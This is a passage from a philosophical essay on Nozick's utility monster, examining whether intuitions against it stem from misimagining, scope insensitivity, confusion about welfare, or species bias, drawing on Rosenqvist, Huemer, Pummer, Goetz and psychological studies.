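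Stroppa also offers a case without victims. The "Monstrous Conclusion" is that for any population, however large and happy, a population of one sufficiently well-off being would be better. Nobody is harmed and there is no inequality, because the being exists alone. Stroppa still finds this deeply counterintuitive, and a reader who agrees cannot be reacting to an image of people starving. But she could still be imagining a being with far too little welfare, a mistake that is easier to make when the being's welfare has to outweigh a hundred billion excellent lives.

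### How another creature takes the monster's place

Rosenqvist explains how readers could make this mistake without noticing. He calls it misimagining: unknowingly imagining a different case from the one described. His explanation depends on a difference between active imagination, in which we intentionally imagine something, and passive imagination, in which details come to mind unprompted. A reader may give a character in a novel black hair, or assume that a far-away country has a functioning healthcare system, without ever intending to. Misimagining then happens in four steps:

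1. The reader takes in a short description, and her passive imagination fills it out with whatever would be natural in such a case.
2. The description also contains an "unnatural" stipulation, one that fits badly with the rest.
3. The details already in place stop her from imagining that the stipulation is true, even though the author has told her to.
4. She forms an intuition about the case in her head and takes it for an intuition about the case on the page.

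His clearest example is a story by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Jack and Jill are arguing in the fast lane of a highway and holding up traffic. A driver called Craig shoots them, and the story ends with the statement that Craig did the right thing. Readers don't accept this. They could accept it if they imagined that the argument was about to set off a bomb that would kill a million people, which nothing in the story rules out. But nobody imagines this, because arguments in the road don't normally set off bombs.

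Readers naturally assume that each additional resource brings the monster less pleasure than the one before and that its pleasure has a maximum, because every creature we know is like that. Chappell gives a similar diagnosis. Suppose a reader of the worked example pictures a creature that gains 10 units of welfare from each of its first 20 units of food and nothing from the rest. Its welfare can never exceed 200, so giving it all 1,000 units of food would reduce the total from 5,000 to 200, and a utilitarian would be as appalled as anyone. The reader's intuition is correct, but it is about a different creature from the one described and does not conflict with utilitarianism.

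A utilitarian would still give this creature its first 20 units, because although two people would die, the total would rise from 5,000 to 5,100. Imagining the creature wrongly can therefore explain why it seems absurd to sacrifice everybody, but not why it seems wrong to sacrifice the first two.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people drop stipulations. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. Participants were told explicitly what an action would lead to, but they substituted their own estimates of how likely that outcome was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. The studies used trolley-style dilemmas, where the stipulated outcomes are much less strange than a life 200 times as good as ours. People probably don't follow stipulations any better when they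 imagine the monster.

*Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001) bears more directly on the assumption that pleasure levels off. Subjects judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were, and gave less weight to changes at the high end of the scale. That is reasonable for money, since a further thousand dollars does less for a rich person. But the subjects discounted high values just as much when the distributions were described in utility ratings, which already allowed for this effect. Greene and Baron think the subjects applied a sensible rule of thumb where it doesn't hold, and suggest that this may explain one classic objection to utilitarian distributions. The subjects may instead have held prioritarian views, which would lead to the same answers without any mistake.

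### Three hours of pleasure for one person

If the problem is that the larger total seems unnatural, we can try to redesign the case so that it seems natural. Adding a bomb that will kill millions unless the monster gets the food would do this, but only by giving everyone an unrelated reason to feed it. Rosenqvist instead replaces the monster with a human being whose pleasure lasts longer but is no stronger. In his version, Tim can use his resources to give 1,000 people ten seconds of strong pleasure each, for a total of 10,000 seconds, or to give one person 11,000 seconds (a little over three hours) of equally strong pleasure.

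Rosenqvist finds that his intuitions now weakly favour the one person. He expects egalitarians to disagree, but presumes that they will object less than they did to the original monster. He admits that the case is "still not ideal", since it will not convince anyone who thinks that pleasures become less valuable as they become more intense. He would also have preferred systematic data to his own intuitions, which he admits his utilitarian beliefs may have corrupted. Finally, he suggests that utility monsters may be unsuitable for testing utilitarianism, because the case depends on a highly unnatural intensity of pleasure.

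One objection is that the repaired case changes other things that matter morally. Rosenqvist replies that readers also add such things to the original case without noticing, so the more detailed version is no worse. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show which change weakened the intuition. In the repaired case, people miss only ten seconds of pleasure, a trivial loss, and nobody has to give up anything they already hold. The case therefore concerns, at most, the monster's claim to something like the crate on the beach.

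We can raise the stakes and keep everything else the same. Suppose Tim can give 100 people 50 more good years each, or give one person 5,500 more good years. The one person's gain is again 10% larger than the others' combined gain. Many readers who would give one person the three hours would surely not give one person the 5,500 years. They may think that the importance of what the hundred would lose matters in its own right, or they may doubt that 5,500 years are really worth 110 times as much as 50.

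### Whether duration can replace intensity

Chappell doubts that 100 extra years of good life are worth twice as much as 50. He argues that it would seem irrational to give up a guaranteed 50 extra years for an even chance of 100 extra years or instant death, even if we did not grow frail with age. He suggests that much of what makes a life go well is completing certain core projects, which fit into a normal lifespan, so further years add only a little. If he is right, making a monster live longer does not give it the enormous welfare that Nozick's case requires. The people who refuse to give one person the 5,500 years would then not be disagreeing with utilitarianism, because giving that person those years would not produce a larger total.

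His gamble is inconclusive, because people who value all the years equally might still turn it down if they dislike risk. (If welfare is defined as what gambles measure, disliking risk is no different from valuing the years unequally.) The gamble also has little bearing on the original repaired case, because nobody's life projects depend on whether a pleasure lasts ten seconds or three hours.

Whether Rosenqvist has changed the subject therefore depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist like him, a long pleasure can contain as much welfare as a shorter, more intense one, and the larger total is genuine whether it comes from intensity or length. On theories that give weight to achievements or to the shape of a life, extra length may soon stop adding much welfare.

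Parfit gives some support to Rosenqvist's decision to keep the intensity fixed. He says that one ordeal can be twice as bad as another if it involves equally intense pain for twice as long. But when two experiences differ greatly in both intensity and length, there is no scale for weighing one against the other, so five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. This creates a problem for the original monster, whose life is supposed to be exactly 200 times as good as a human's. If such comparisons are only rough, the monster might still be far better off than any of us, but there may be no truth about whether it wins when the margin is narrow, as it was at 5.1 units of welfare per unit of food.

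A very long life can also make a utility monster of a creature that nobody would want to be. Parfit compares a century of ecstasy with an eternity of life barely worth living, whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. He would prefer the century, and claims that no number of drab days could be as good for him. If each drab day added the same amount of welfare, a creature that lived long enough would have more total welfare than the hundred people. We can easily imagine such a creature, so Parfit's original reply doesn't help utilitarians here. People may reject its claims because they doubt that drab days within a single life add up to a better life. Rosenqvist avoids this difficulty by keeping the pleasure strong throughout.

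Chappell's own solution is a monster that starts out in extreme suffering, which raises separate questions.

### Telling which case an intuition is about

Readers can check their own intuition by asking whether they would still object if feeding the monster really did increase total well-being, and why. A reader who answers "It can't possibly need all that food" has misimagined the case, because she is picturing a creature whose pleasure levels off. If her objection disappears once she corrects the picture, it was not evidence against utilitarianism. Readers who answer "It would gain that much, but it is already so well off that the gain matters less" or "It would gain that much, but the food belongs to other people" are objecting to the monster as described.

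Repeating the stipulation may not be enough, since participants in the experiments by Ryazanov and colleagues were explicitly told the outcomes. It helps to work out both totals before judging. Rosenqvist also suggests reading fiction set in a world where giving certain people a great deal does produce the most pleasure, until this seems natural. Fantasy readers learn what a wizard can and cannot do in the same way.

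The case is simpler with only two parties. One person has ten units of food and a welfare of 50, and the creature would have a welfare of 100 if it ate the food. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill the person to feed the creature has imagined the case as described. She can repeat the comparison with the food going to two ordinary patients instead, with a welfare of 50 each. If she objects to the creature but not to the patients, she can trust that reaction more than any horror at a monster that eats the world.

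## Checking whether the intuition misjudges large quantities

A reader may picture the monster exactly as described and still have little feeling for how much its welfare is worth. She may read that its gain of 10,000 is twice the people's loss of 5,000, yet her sense that feeding it is wrong may not depend on either figure. Experiments suggest that judgements of value are often insensitive to quantity in this way, and several philosophers have used this finding to defend the repugnant conclusion. It is less clear that the finding supports the monster's claims, because the monster is one being with a huge welfare rather than a huge number of beings.

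### Experiments on birds and human lives

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for judgements of value to change little when the quantity at stake changes a lot. In the best-known demonstration, Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds.

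The result is weaker evidence of misjudgment than it looks. Each group saw only one number, so nobody had to say that 200,000 birds matter hardly more than 2,000. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Someone who mainly wanted the population to survive had little reason to pay more for the largest number.

Judgments about saving lives show a similar pattern. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, so the implied value of each life fell from about $1,100 to $100. This seems to be because people cared about the proportion saved as well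 as the number.

Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments on why people neglect quantity. The results generally went against three explanations: that people think of their answer as a contribution to a cause, that they pay for the warm glow of taking part, and that they have a fixed budget for causes of that kind. The results fitted better with the idea that people attend to the type of good and not its amount. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, similarly concludes that people often judge how important a good is and ignore its quantity. If readers do this with the monster, they may be comparing "a creature's pleasure" with "human lives" without using the numbers.

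A related finding, that people give more to a single identified victim than to a group described in statistics, has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated two well-known studies with hypothetical donations and found no such effect. Their participants didn't give more to the larger number of victims either, which is some evidence of scope insensitivity.

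### Broome and Huemer on numbers beyond intuition

Broome (2004), in *Weighing Lives*, thinks that even the best philosophers cannot intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. He compares ethics with building bridges. Early builders could judge a log by eye because they had handled wood and stone for years. Such intuition failed once people began to span broad rivers with steel, and the cables of a suspension bridge still look too thin to most of us. Our moral intuitions likewise come from dealing with the few people around us, so Broome thinks we need a careful theory to judge cases involving vastly more people.

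Broome notes that an engineer learns of a mistake when the bridge falls down, but nothing comparable exposes a mistake in moral theory. He takes this as a reason for extra care. It also makes his argument difficult to use on the monster's behalf, because we have to know which theory to extend. Utilitarians, prioritarians and believers in rights can all agree that a doctor should treat five patients instead of one, but they disagree about the monster, and relying on theory doesn't settle which of them is right.

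Huemer gives a more detailed diagnosis, listing several distortions that could make us underrate a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living. These distortions affect our judgment of the monster in quite different ways.

The egoistic bias comes from asking which world we would prefer to live in. We would choose the small, ecstatic population without considering how many more people get to live in the large one. In the worked example, most readers probably imagine being one of the hundred and want to keep their own food, without considering what the monster would gain, so the bias works against the monster. But it can't explain Stroppa's reaction to the Monstrous Conclusion, in which a single being exists alone with enormous welfare. That would be the best world to live in, so a reader with this bias ought to like it.

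Huemer observes that large numbers all feel much the same to us. Most of us would be hardly more enthusiastic about a billion years of some pleasure than about a million, although it is a thousand times as much. This applies directly to a monster whose welfare comes from a very long life. It does not obviously apply to one whose pleasures are very intense, but intensity raises a similar problem. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* argues that people who feel fine cannot understand how bad extreme suffering is, and uses this to defend the view that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. If people also cannot understand how good extreme pleasure is, which seems likely, we underrate this monster's gain too.

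We also misjudge how small quantities add up. Huemer cites a study in which people were more willing to wear seatbelts when told the risk of injury over a lifetime than when told the tiny risk per trip. He also gives the example of a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. Folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. In the monster's case, though, the small quantities are usually the losses of the people it takes from. If it took a minor comfort from each of a billion people, we would probably underestimate their combined loss, and the monster's claims would look better than they are.

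Two further distortions hardly matter to the worked example. Huemer thinks we cannot reliably tell slightly good lives from slightly bad ones, because it is hard to weigh a mixture of good and bad things so finely, and we may easily mistake a life at level −1 for one at level 2. This might lead us to misjudge the lives of the billions on starvation rations in Parfit's version, but in the worked example the hundred people are at level 50 before the monster eats and dead afterwards. Huemer also suspects a bias in favour of people who already exist. A friend might advise a couple that it would be better not to have a third child, yet hesitate to say twenty years later that it would have been better if that child had never been born. This bias could distort our view of monsters that nobody has created yet, but the monster in the example already exists.

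### Both sides of the comparison shrink

Scope insensitivity affects our sense of the people's loss as well as the monster's gain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that our feelings grow with the square root of a quantity, so that something a hundred times as large feels only ten times as important. What happens then depends on which quantities we underrate:

| What we underrate | 100 people at 50 | Monster at 10,000 |
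|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Both the number of lives and the welfare in each | 71 | 100 |
| Only the number of lives | 500 | 10,000 |
| Only the welfare in each life | 707 | 100 |

If we are equally insensitive to the number of lives and to the amount of welfare in a life, the monster still wins. If we are insensitive only to the number of lives, it wins by more than it should. The hundred people win only in the last row, where we count lives correctly but underrate how much welfare a life can contain.

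A utilitarian cannot discredit the intuition just by citing experiments in which people neglect numbers. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people undervalue additional lives, and in Nozick's case the additional lives belong to the monster's victims. By itself, that finding suggests we should object to the monster even more than we do. The utilitarian needs evidence that we are especially bad at appreciating large amounts of welfare within one life.

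### Treating welfare as if it were money

Greene and Baron provide some evidence of this kind, since their subjects discounted high values as much in utility ratings as in dollars or years of life. Besides judging distributions, the subjects rated how good each individual's outcome was. In an invented example, a subject rates a life of 40 years at 70 and a life of 80 years at 100. Her ratings already reflect that the second 40 years add less than the first, since they add only 30 points. If she then also treats the step from 70 to 100 as worth less because it is at the top of the scale, as Greene and Baron's subjects did, she makes the same deduction twice.

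The habit makes sense for money. Pummer (2013) notes in his thesis, *The Ethics of Distribution*, that $10,000 would probably benefit a poor Kenyan child more than a Hollywood millionaire. But a disabled American child who is just as badly off might gain very little, because the money would pay for only a fraction of her medical supplies, and some millionaires get a lot of pleasure from every extra $10,000. The reason for the habit doesn't apply to welfare at all, because a unit of welfare is the same size of benefit whoever gets it.

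A reader who treats the monster's 10,000 units of welfare like a fortune in dollars will therefore undervalue them. If she discounts by the square root, she gets the bottom row of the table and prefers the people by 707 to 100. This differs from misimagining, since she may accept that the monster gains that much and misjudge only what the gain is worth.

But a prioritarian arrives at the same figures on purpose. She knows that an extra unit benefits the monster as much as anybody else, but gives it less weight because the monster is already well off. We cannot tell from the subjects' answers to questions about distributions whether they were confused about welfare or cared more about the worse off. Calling the answers a bias requires a standard of correctness. *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments* (Baron, 1993) takes that standard from utilitarianism, which is reasonable in a study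 of how people depart from utilitarianism. But it would be circular to use the resulting list of biases as evidence that utilitarianism is right about the monster.

A further result from Greene and Baron seems more favorable to the utilitarian. In one experiment, people judging gambles were risk-averse about utility itself, just as they are about money. Someone choosing a gamble for herself has no worse-off person to give priority to, so a general confusion about welfare may explain both this risk aversion and the aversion to inequality. However, caution about one's own welfare is not obviously a confusion, and for anyone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions, it should match her attitude to inequality.

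There is also some reason to doubt that people simply apply one rule about money to everything else. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* uses hypothetical choices to estimate how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people have more to spend. On the usual scale, a figure of 1 means that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. The median estimates range from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the kind of choice, and the fall is steepest in situations involving altruism, ahead of those involving risk. If people were only reporting how much pleasure money brings, we would expect the figures to be closer together. The steeper fall in altruistic choices may reflect what people think about helping others.

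A better test would be to explain the double deduction to the subjects and let them answer again. Those who change their answers were making a mistake. Those who say they understood and still think a benefit matters less at 10,000 than at 50 hold a moral view that a utilitarian has to argue against.

Prioritarianism faces a similar problem. Pummer describes a "Priority Monster", a being so much worse off than anyone we know that prioritarians seem to have to give it tiny benefits even if others suffer enormously as a result. In one example, Jane is so miserable that her life is not worth living, and the Priority Monster is just as miserable for far longer. Most people think we should spare Jane many years of misery rather than spare the Priority Monster a mild headache. Pummer argues that utilitarians can easily agree, while prioritarians cannot plausibly avoid the opposite conclusion. So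 someone who rejects the utility monster on prioritarian grounds still faces strange cases, though this does not show that their response to the original case was a miscalculation.

### Pummer's argument from smaller numbers

Even if nobody can grasp very large numbers, we may be able to work out what we would think if we could. Pummer (2013) argues this in *Intuitions about large number cases* by comparing two years of excruciating torture for one person with one minute of a mildly annoying hangnail for each of a very large number of people. Many of us feel that no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture. A sceptic replies that we cannot imagine enough hangnails to judge.

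Pummer grants that we cannot. He asks us to start with amounts we can imagine and increase them:

1. Two years of torture seem worse than 4 years' worth of hangnail pains, and also worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years' worth.
2. If there were some number of hangnails that would seem worse than the torture once we grasped it, we would become less confident as we got closer to it.
3. We do not become less confident.
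4. So we would probably still think the torture worse if we could imagine any number of hangnails, and this gives us a reason to believe it now.

Pummer considers the reply that some people do lose confidence. He suggests they may be confusing the true claim that more hangnails are worse than fewer with the claim that the hangnails are getting closer to being as bad as the torture. He also considers an opposing argument. If 10,000 hangnails are worse than one second of torture, then perhaps 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on up to two years. Pummer answers that many of us stop agreeing once the torture lasts minutes or hours, long before the numbers get too large to imagine. He addresses only people who have these reactions, and does not say that everyone ought to have them.

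The second step is the weak point. A billion years' worth of hangnails is nearly eight million times as much as 128 years' worth. If our confidence fell by the same amount for every added year, we would notice no change over the range we can imagine. The argument is stronger if confidence falls with each doubling. It takes about 28 doublings to get from 4 years to a billion, and Pummer thinks we can imagine a football stadium full of people who each have a year of hangnails. A stadium of 50,000 people would take us through almost half of those doublings. It would be somewhat surprising if our confidence stayed steady for that long and then collapsed.

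Applying this to the monster is harder. Suppose feeding it would kill a hundred people, each losing 50 units of welfare, and let the monster's gain rise from 100 to 200, 400 and beyond. Under utilitarianism, we should feed it once the gain exceeds 5,000. If the gain comes from intensity, we probably can't imagine it after a doubling or two, when the monster's life becomes better than any human life, so steady confidence up to that point is weak evidence about what we would think at 5,000. A gain from length is easier to imagine. We could compare 50 extra years for each of a hundred people with 200, 400 or 800 extra years for one person. A reader who feels no inclination to favour the one person as the years increase has the kind of evidence Pummer describes, while a reader who begins to waver should be less sure of what she would think about 5,500 years.

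The hangnail intuition also conflicts with the objection that one being's interests could not outweigh everybody else's combined. People who think that no number of hangnails could be worse than torture believe that one person's interests can outweigh those of any number of others, if each of the others loses only a little. They may still refuse to let a hundred people die for the monster's pleasure, but they cannot refuse merely because the monster is outnumbered.

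### Mogensen on the psychological evidence

Pummer accepts in his reply that we can't imagine large numbers. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, disputes that this is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about them. He responds to Broome and Huemer, and to arguments by Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton that rely more on experiments. He examines four kinds of evidence: scope insensitivity in studies of what people would pay, declining sensitivity to additional lives, the limits of the brain's basic systems for number, and stronger feelings for single victims than for groups. He concludes that none of these should convince us to distrust the intuitions.

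This seems right for the monster, at least. The people in the bird study each saw one number and named a price, whereas readers of the worked example see both totals and say which outcome is better. An error in pricing birds need not carry over to that comparison, and hardly anyone shown all three numbers would deny that saving 200,000 birds is better than saving 2,000. The declining sensitivity to lives favours the monster, as the table showed. The brain's basic number systems are exact only for three or four objects, but their approximate sense of larger numbers is enough to tell a hundred people from one. If people did care more about single victims than about groups, that would also favour the monster, since it is the single individual in this case.

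Parfit doubts whether we can even imagine a life millions of times as good as ours, and that doubt is enough to make an intuition about such a life weak. The preceding points don't make the intuition stronger, but they do mean that the charge of scope insensitivity adds little to his doubt.

### The same trade with small numbers

Huemer himself suggests a way to avoid the problem. Some people feel that no amount of mild pleasure could be as good as fifty years of ecstasy. He proposes replacing the fifty years with one second, so that the competing amount of mild pleasure is small enough to grasp. He finds that the ecstasy then no longer seems better than any amount of mild pleasure. We can scale down the utility monster example in the same way.

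Suppose eleven people each have a welfare of 50, and one action would lower the welfare of ten of them by 1 unit each and raise the eleventh's by 11. The total would rise from 550 to 551, so a utilitarian should do it. All the numbers are easy to grasp, and nobody ends up starving or much happier than an ordinary person. If a reader still objects, an inability to grasp large quantities cannot fully explain the objection.

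If she objects when the gain barely exceeds the combined loss, she might only doubt that anyone can measure welfare that precisely. She can set the eleventh person's gain at 20, twice the combined loss, as in the worked example. If she then agrees, she had no objection to one person's gain outweighing the losses of ten.

If she still objects, she can vary the eleventh person's starting welfare. A prioritarian who weighs welfare by its square root would accept even the original trade if everyone started at 50, but would reject it if the eleventh person started at 100 instead, because the gain of 11 would then count for less than the ten small losses. A reader whose judgments follow this pattern is either giving priority to the worse off or treating welfare like money, and the numbers are small enough for her to check which. A reader who objects wherever the eleventh person starts has some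 other reason. To check whether she objects to taking things from people, she can suppose that nobody owns the benefits yet and that we must choose between giving 1 unit to each of ten people and giving 11 units to one.

Existing experiments suggest that many people would resist. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) studied dilemmas in which someone can save several people by diverting a threat towards fewer. Ordinary judgement is supposed to be most utilitarian in these cases. People thought it was sometimes acceptable to save the most lives, but they did not think it was required, and they did not accept trades that left total welfare unchanged. Scope insensitivity cannot explain these answers, because people easily grasp the difference between one death and five. The answers also support utilitarianism less than utilitarians might hope, because utilitarianism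 says that saving more people is required.

Huemer thinks we should be more willing to give up an intuition if it is "bare", meaning that other intuitions don't significantly support it and it has no satisfactory theoretical explanation. Someone who objects to the small trade has other intuitions to support her objection to the large one. Someone who accepts the small trade should look for the point at which she changes her mind. She can first increase the numbers to a hundred people who lose 1 unit each and one person who gains 200. She can then raise each person's loss towards 50 and the one person's gain proportionally towards 10,000. If she begins to object only when the losses become fatal, she is responding to what each person loses. She has not lost track of the number of people or the ratio of gain to loss, because both stayed the same as the losses grew.

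## Checking for bias towards our own species and our own side

A reader who has pictured the monster correctly and followed the sums may still be a poor judge of the case, because she is human and the monster is not. She is also likely to have the egoistic bias that Huemer describes, and to picture herself among the hundred people who starve. A utilitarian can therefore suspect her of favouring both her own species and herself. If she favoured only herself, she would object just as strongly to starving for another human, whereas if she favoured only humans, she would object even when strangers starve and she is safe.

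### What speciesism means

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Kinship's *Why Do Children Prefer to Save Dogs Over People?* quotes his definition of it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. Singer puts it on a level with racism and sexism. In a passage that *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes, he argues that human equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a claim about their abilities, and that it holds however much they differ in intelligence or strength. He extends the rule to animals, so that equal interests count equally whatever the species.

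A reader is speciesist about the monster if she gives a unit of its welfare less weight because it is not human. Some preferences for humans are not speciesist in this sense. In an online discussion at the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer wrote that killing an animal painlessly is less seriously wrong if the animal has a less clear sense of its own future. He can therefore save a person before a mouse because the person would lose more. Nobody can use that reason against the monster, which by stipulation gains more than the people lose.

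Even a fairly mild bias would explain the reader's verdict on the worked example. The monster gains only twice what the people lose, so anyone who counts its welfare at less than half its value will side with the people. If the monster gained 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of food instead of 10, she would have to count its welfare at less than 1/200 of its value to side with them. A reader who objects just as firmly in that case is either extremely biased or objecting to something else.

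### The argument from how people treat animals

Nozick had already remarked that people may be to animals much what the monster is to people. In *Humans are utility monsters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Goetz uses this comparison against anyone who finds the monster repugnant. Goetz imagines a monster that gains so much because its brain is more highly developed, and a million lesser minds that give up everything for it. With nine billion such monsters, 9 × 10¹⁵ lesser minds would give up everything. Goetz thinks this resembles our own world, where ants alone may number about 10¹⁵, and few people are troubled by it. For example, when a government plans a hydroelectric dam, nobody counts the losses to squirrels in the valley.

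Goetz imagines an opponent of utilitarianism who protests that humans are so much more intelligent and emotionally complex than nematodes (tiny worms) that it would be repugnant to wipe out humanity to save any number of them. He answers that a real utility monster would look exactly like that. By her own standards, the opponent should complain that utilitarianism is too hard on monsters, because it might favour the worms if there were enough of them.

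Goetz does not himself accept the monster's claims. He argues from consistency that if humans may take from animals because human lives hold more value, then a being whose life holds more value than ours may take from us. But the squirrel example weakens this comparison. The monster's claim depends on counting everyone's losses in full and finding that its own gain is still larger. If people do not count the squirrels' losses at all, they have not made that calculation, so their conduct sets no precedent for acting on its result.

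Someone who has thought about it and believes that human gains outweigh animals' losses needs a better answer. She could keep her view of animals and accept the monster's claims. This is consistent, but those claims are then only as well supported as our treatment of animals, and she should check which treatment she means. If she would carry a child out of a fire before a dog, she has agreed only that help should go to whoever would lose more without it, a principle that applies to the crate on the beach. If she eats pork, she has agreed to killing, but perhaps not on utilitarian grounds, because the pig may well lose more than she gains from the meal.

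She could instead reject the monster's claims and change how she treats animals. Giving up meat would not be enough, since medical research, dams and ploughs also kill animals for human benefit. She could still rescue humans first, because refusing to kill for a benefit does not require her to be neutral about whom to help. But her new diet would not count against utilitarianism. Singer recommends much the same change on utilitarian grounds. If farmed animals lose more than diners gain, diners are not utility monsters.

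Or she could point to a relevant difference between animals and people. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) explain in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* that Kant thought our rational nature makes us priceless, so nobody may include us in a calculation of costs and benefits. If she puts humans first for this reason, or because humans have rights that animals lack, Goetz's argument as it stands doesn't apply to her, because she never claimed that humans may take from animals whenever humans gain more. She would give no priority to an ecstatic monster with the mind of a cow, and she would grant a monster that reasons as well as we do the same rights we have.

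This position may leave out infants and some severely disabled people, who do not reason as most adults do but whom she surely wants to protect. And if rationality comes in degrees, a more rational monster might rank above us. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks that moral status does come in degrees, and *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes him as conceding that smarter people have more of a right to live. To avoid this, she needs a threshold above which everyone has equal status, much as every adult has one vote, however wise. It is reasonable to believe in such a threshold, but she should be able to explain why there is no second one above us.

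### Experiments that separate species from intelligence

Goetz's argument applies only to people who put humans first because they think human lives contain more value. Psychologists have tested why people put humans first, and this seems to be only part of most people's reason.

Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 children and adults whether to save humans or animals. Almost all the adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Children aged 5 to 9 often chose several dogs over one human, and most of them chose 10 pigs over one human. Dogs and pigs differ from us in both species and mental capacity, so we can't tell from these answers which of those differences people care about.

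*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies, with 2,217 participants, designed to separate the effects of species and mental capacity. In one, 253 Americans faced a hypothetical choice between giving a single dose of life-saving medicine to a human or to a chimpanzee. In some cases, scientists had raised the chimpanzee's mental capacities to human level or beyond. When the two had equal capacities, 70% of participants put the human first and 3% the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee had greater capacities, 53% still put the human first, 29% chose the chimpanzee, and the rest thought either choice equally right.

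Another of the studies replaced the chimpanzees with "Atlans", an invented alien species whose typical members have language, politics and a culture like ours. Across several pairings, 55% of participants favoured the human, 36% would flip a coin and 9% favoured the Atlan. When monkeys replaced the Atlans, 85% favoured the human. So part of the apparent loyalty to humans may be a low opinion of animals, which wouldn't apply to an alien monster. When an intelligent Atlan and a human with very limited mental capacities both needed help, the average answer was to flip a coin.

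In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues gave similar choices to 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards, about half of them children aged 6 to 10. Participants heard a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all felt emotions and pain equally. Two boats were sinking, and the participant could save only one. In the averages below, −1 means that everyone saved the person and 1 means that everyone saved the monkey or monkeys.

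| A smart person, or... | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| a monkey smarter than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| five equally smart monkeys | not asked | not asked | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The first row is strong evidence of speciesism among adults, since the person and the monkey differ only in species. The other rows suggest that the preference has limits. Spanish adults were almost evenly split between one person and five equally smart monkeys. If we read that, very crudely, as valuing a person five times as highly as a monkey, the same discount would cut the monster's 10,000 to 2,000, and the hundred people would keep their food. They would still lose it to a monster that gained 30 units of welfare from each unit of food, because a fifth of 30,000 is 6,000.

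These choices still differ from Nozick's case, because the monster is special in how much welfare it gains, while the cleverest monkey in the story felt no more than anyone else. The 2020 studies by Caviola and colleagues came closer. Across ten studies with 4,662 participants, people thought it more acceptable to kill a few animals to save many animals than to kill a few humans to save many humans, even when the researchers described the animals as able to suffer more than some of the humans. So at least some people let species override facts about welfare, as the utilitarian suspects.

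It is harder to tell whether they are making a mistake. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) suggests that speciesism may involve similar psychological mechanisms to other prejudices, which is some reason to distrust it. But *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that people gave humans more priority when they deliberated than when they thought emotionally, so the preference does not behave like a gut reaction that disappears on reflection. It is also stronger in adults than in children. A utilitarian can say that adults have absorbed a prejudice from their culture and use deliberation to defend it, while her opponent can say that adults have learned a reason children don't yet appreciate. In Kahane's terms, the experiments support the causal premise of a debunking argument. Surveys can't establish the other premise, that the process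 is off track, because it depends on whether being human matters morally.

The experiments also make it hard to accuse the same person of both species bias and the inconsistency Goetz describes. Someone who puts humans first simply because they are human has never accepted that greater welfare entitles anyone to take from others, so Goetz's argument does not show that she is inconsistent. The argument does apply to her if she puts humans first because their lives contain more welfare, but then she is not a speciesist. Most participants gave some weight to both species and mental capacity, so each criticism probably applies to them in part.

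### Williams and Singer on loyalty to humans

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that we need not be ashamed of favouring humans. As Grau explains, Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" starts from the claim that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, are important. In his view, humans are more important to us, and our special concern for them needs no further justification. Critics who would rather value rationality or sentience have no better justification, because those have no cosmic importance either.

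Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the world would be better without our prejudices, or even without us. He suspects that critics of speciesism would have to collaborate with them. He thinks only one question remains, which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes: "Which side are you on?" Williams compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group resisting domination by another, and he acknowledges that such loyalties often bring lies and violence.

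In a 2009 reply quoted by Grau, Singer says he is "on the side that does what is right". If a fair-minded and well-informed judge found that only the removal of our species could prevent much greater injustice and misery, Singer thinks we should overcome our tribal instinct and accept the verdict. A reader could agree with him and still refuse the monster, since the monster in the worked example begins at 0 and wants bliss, not relief from misery. Singer could not easily refuse it for that reason, because he counts pleasures as well as pains.

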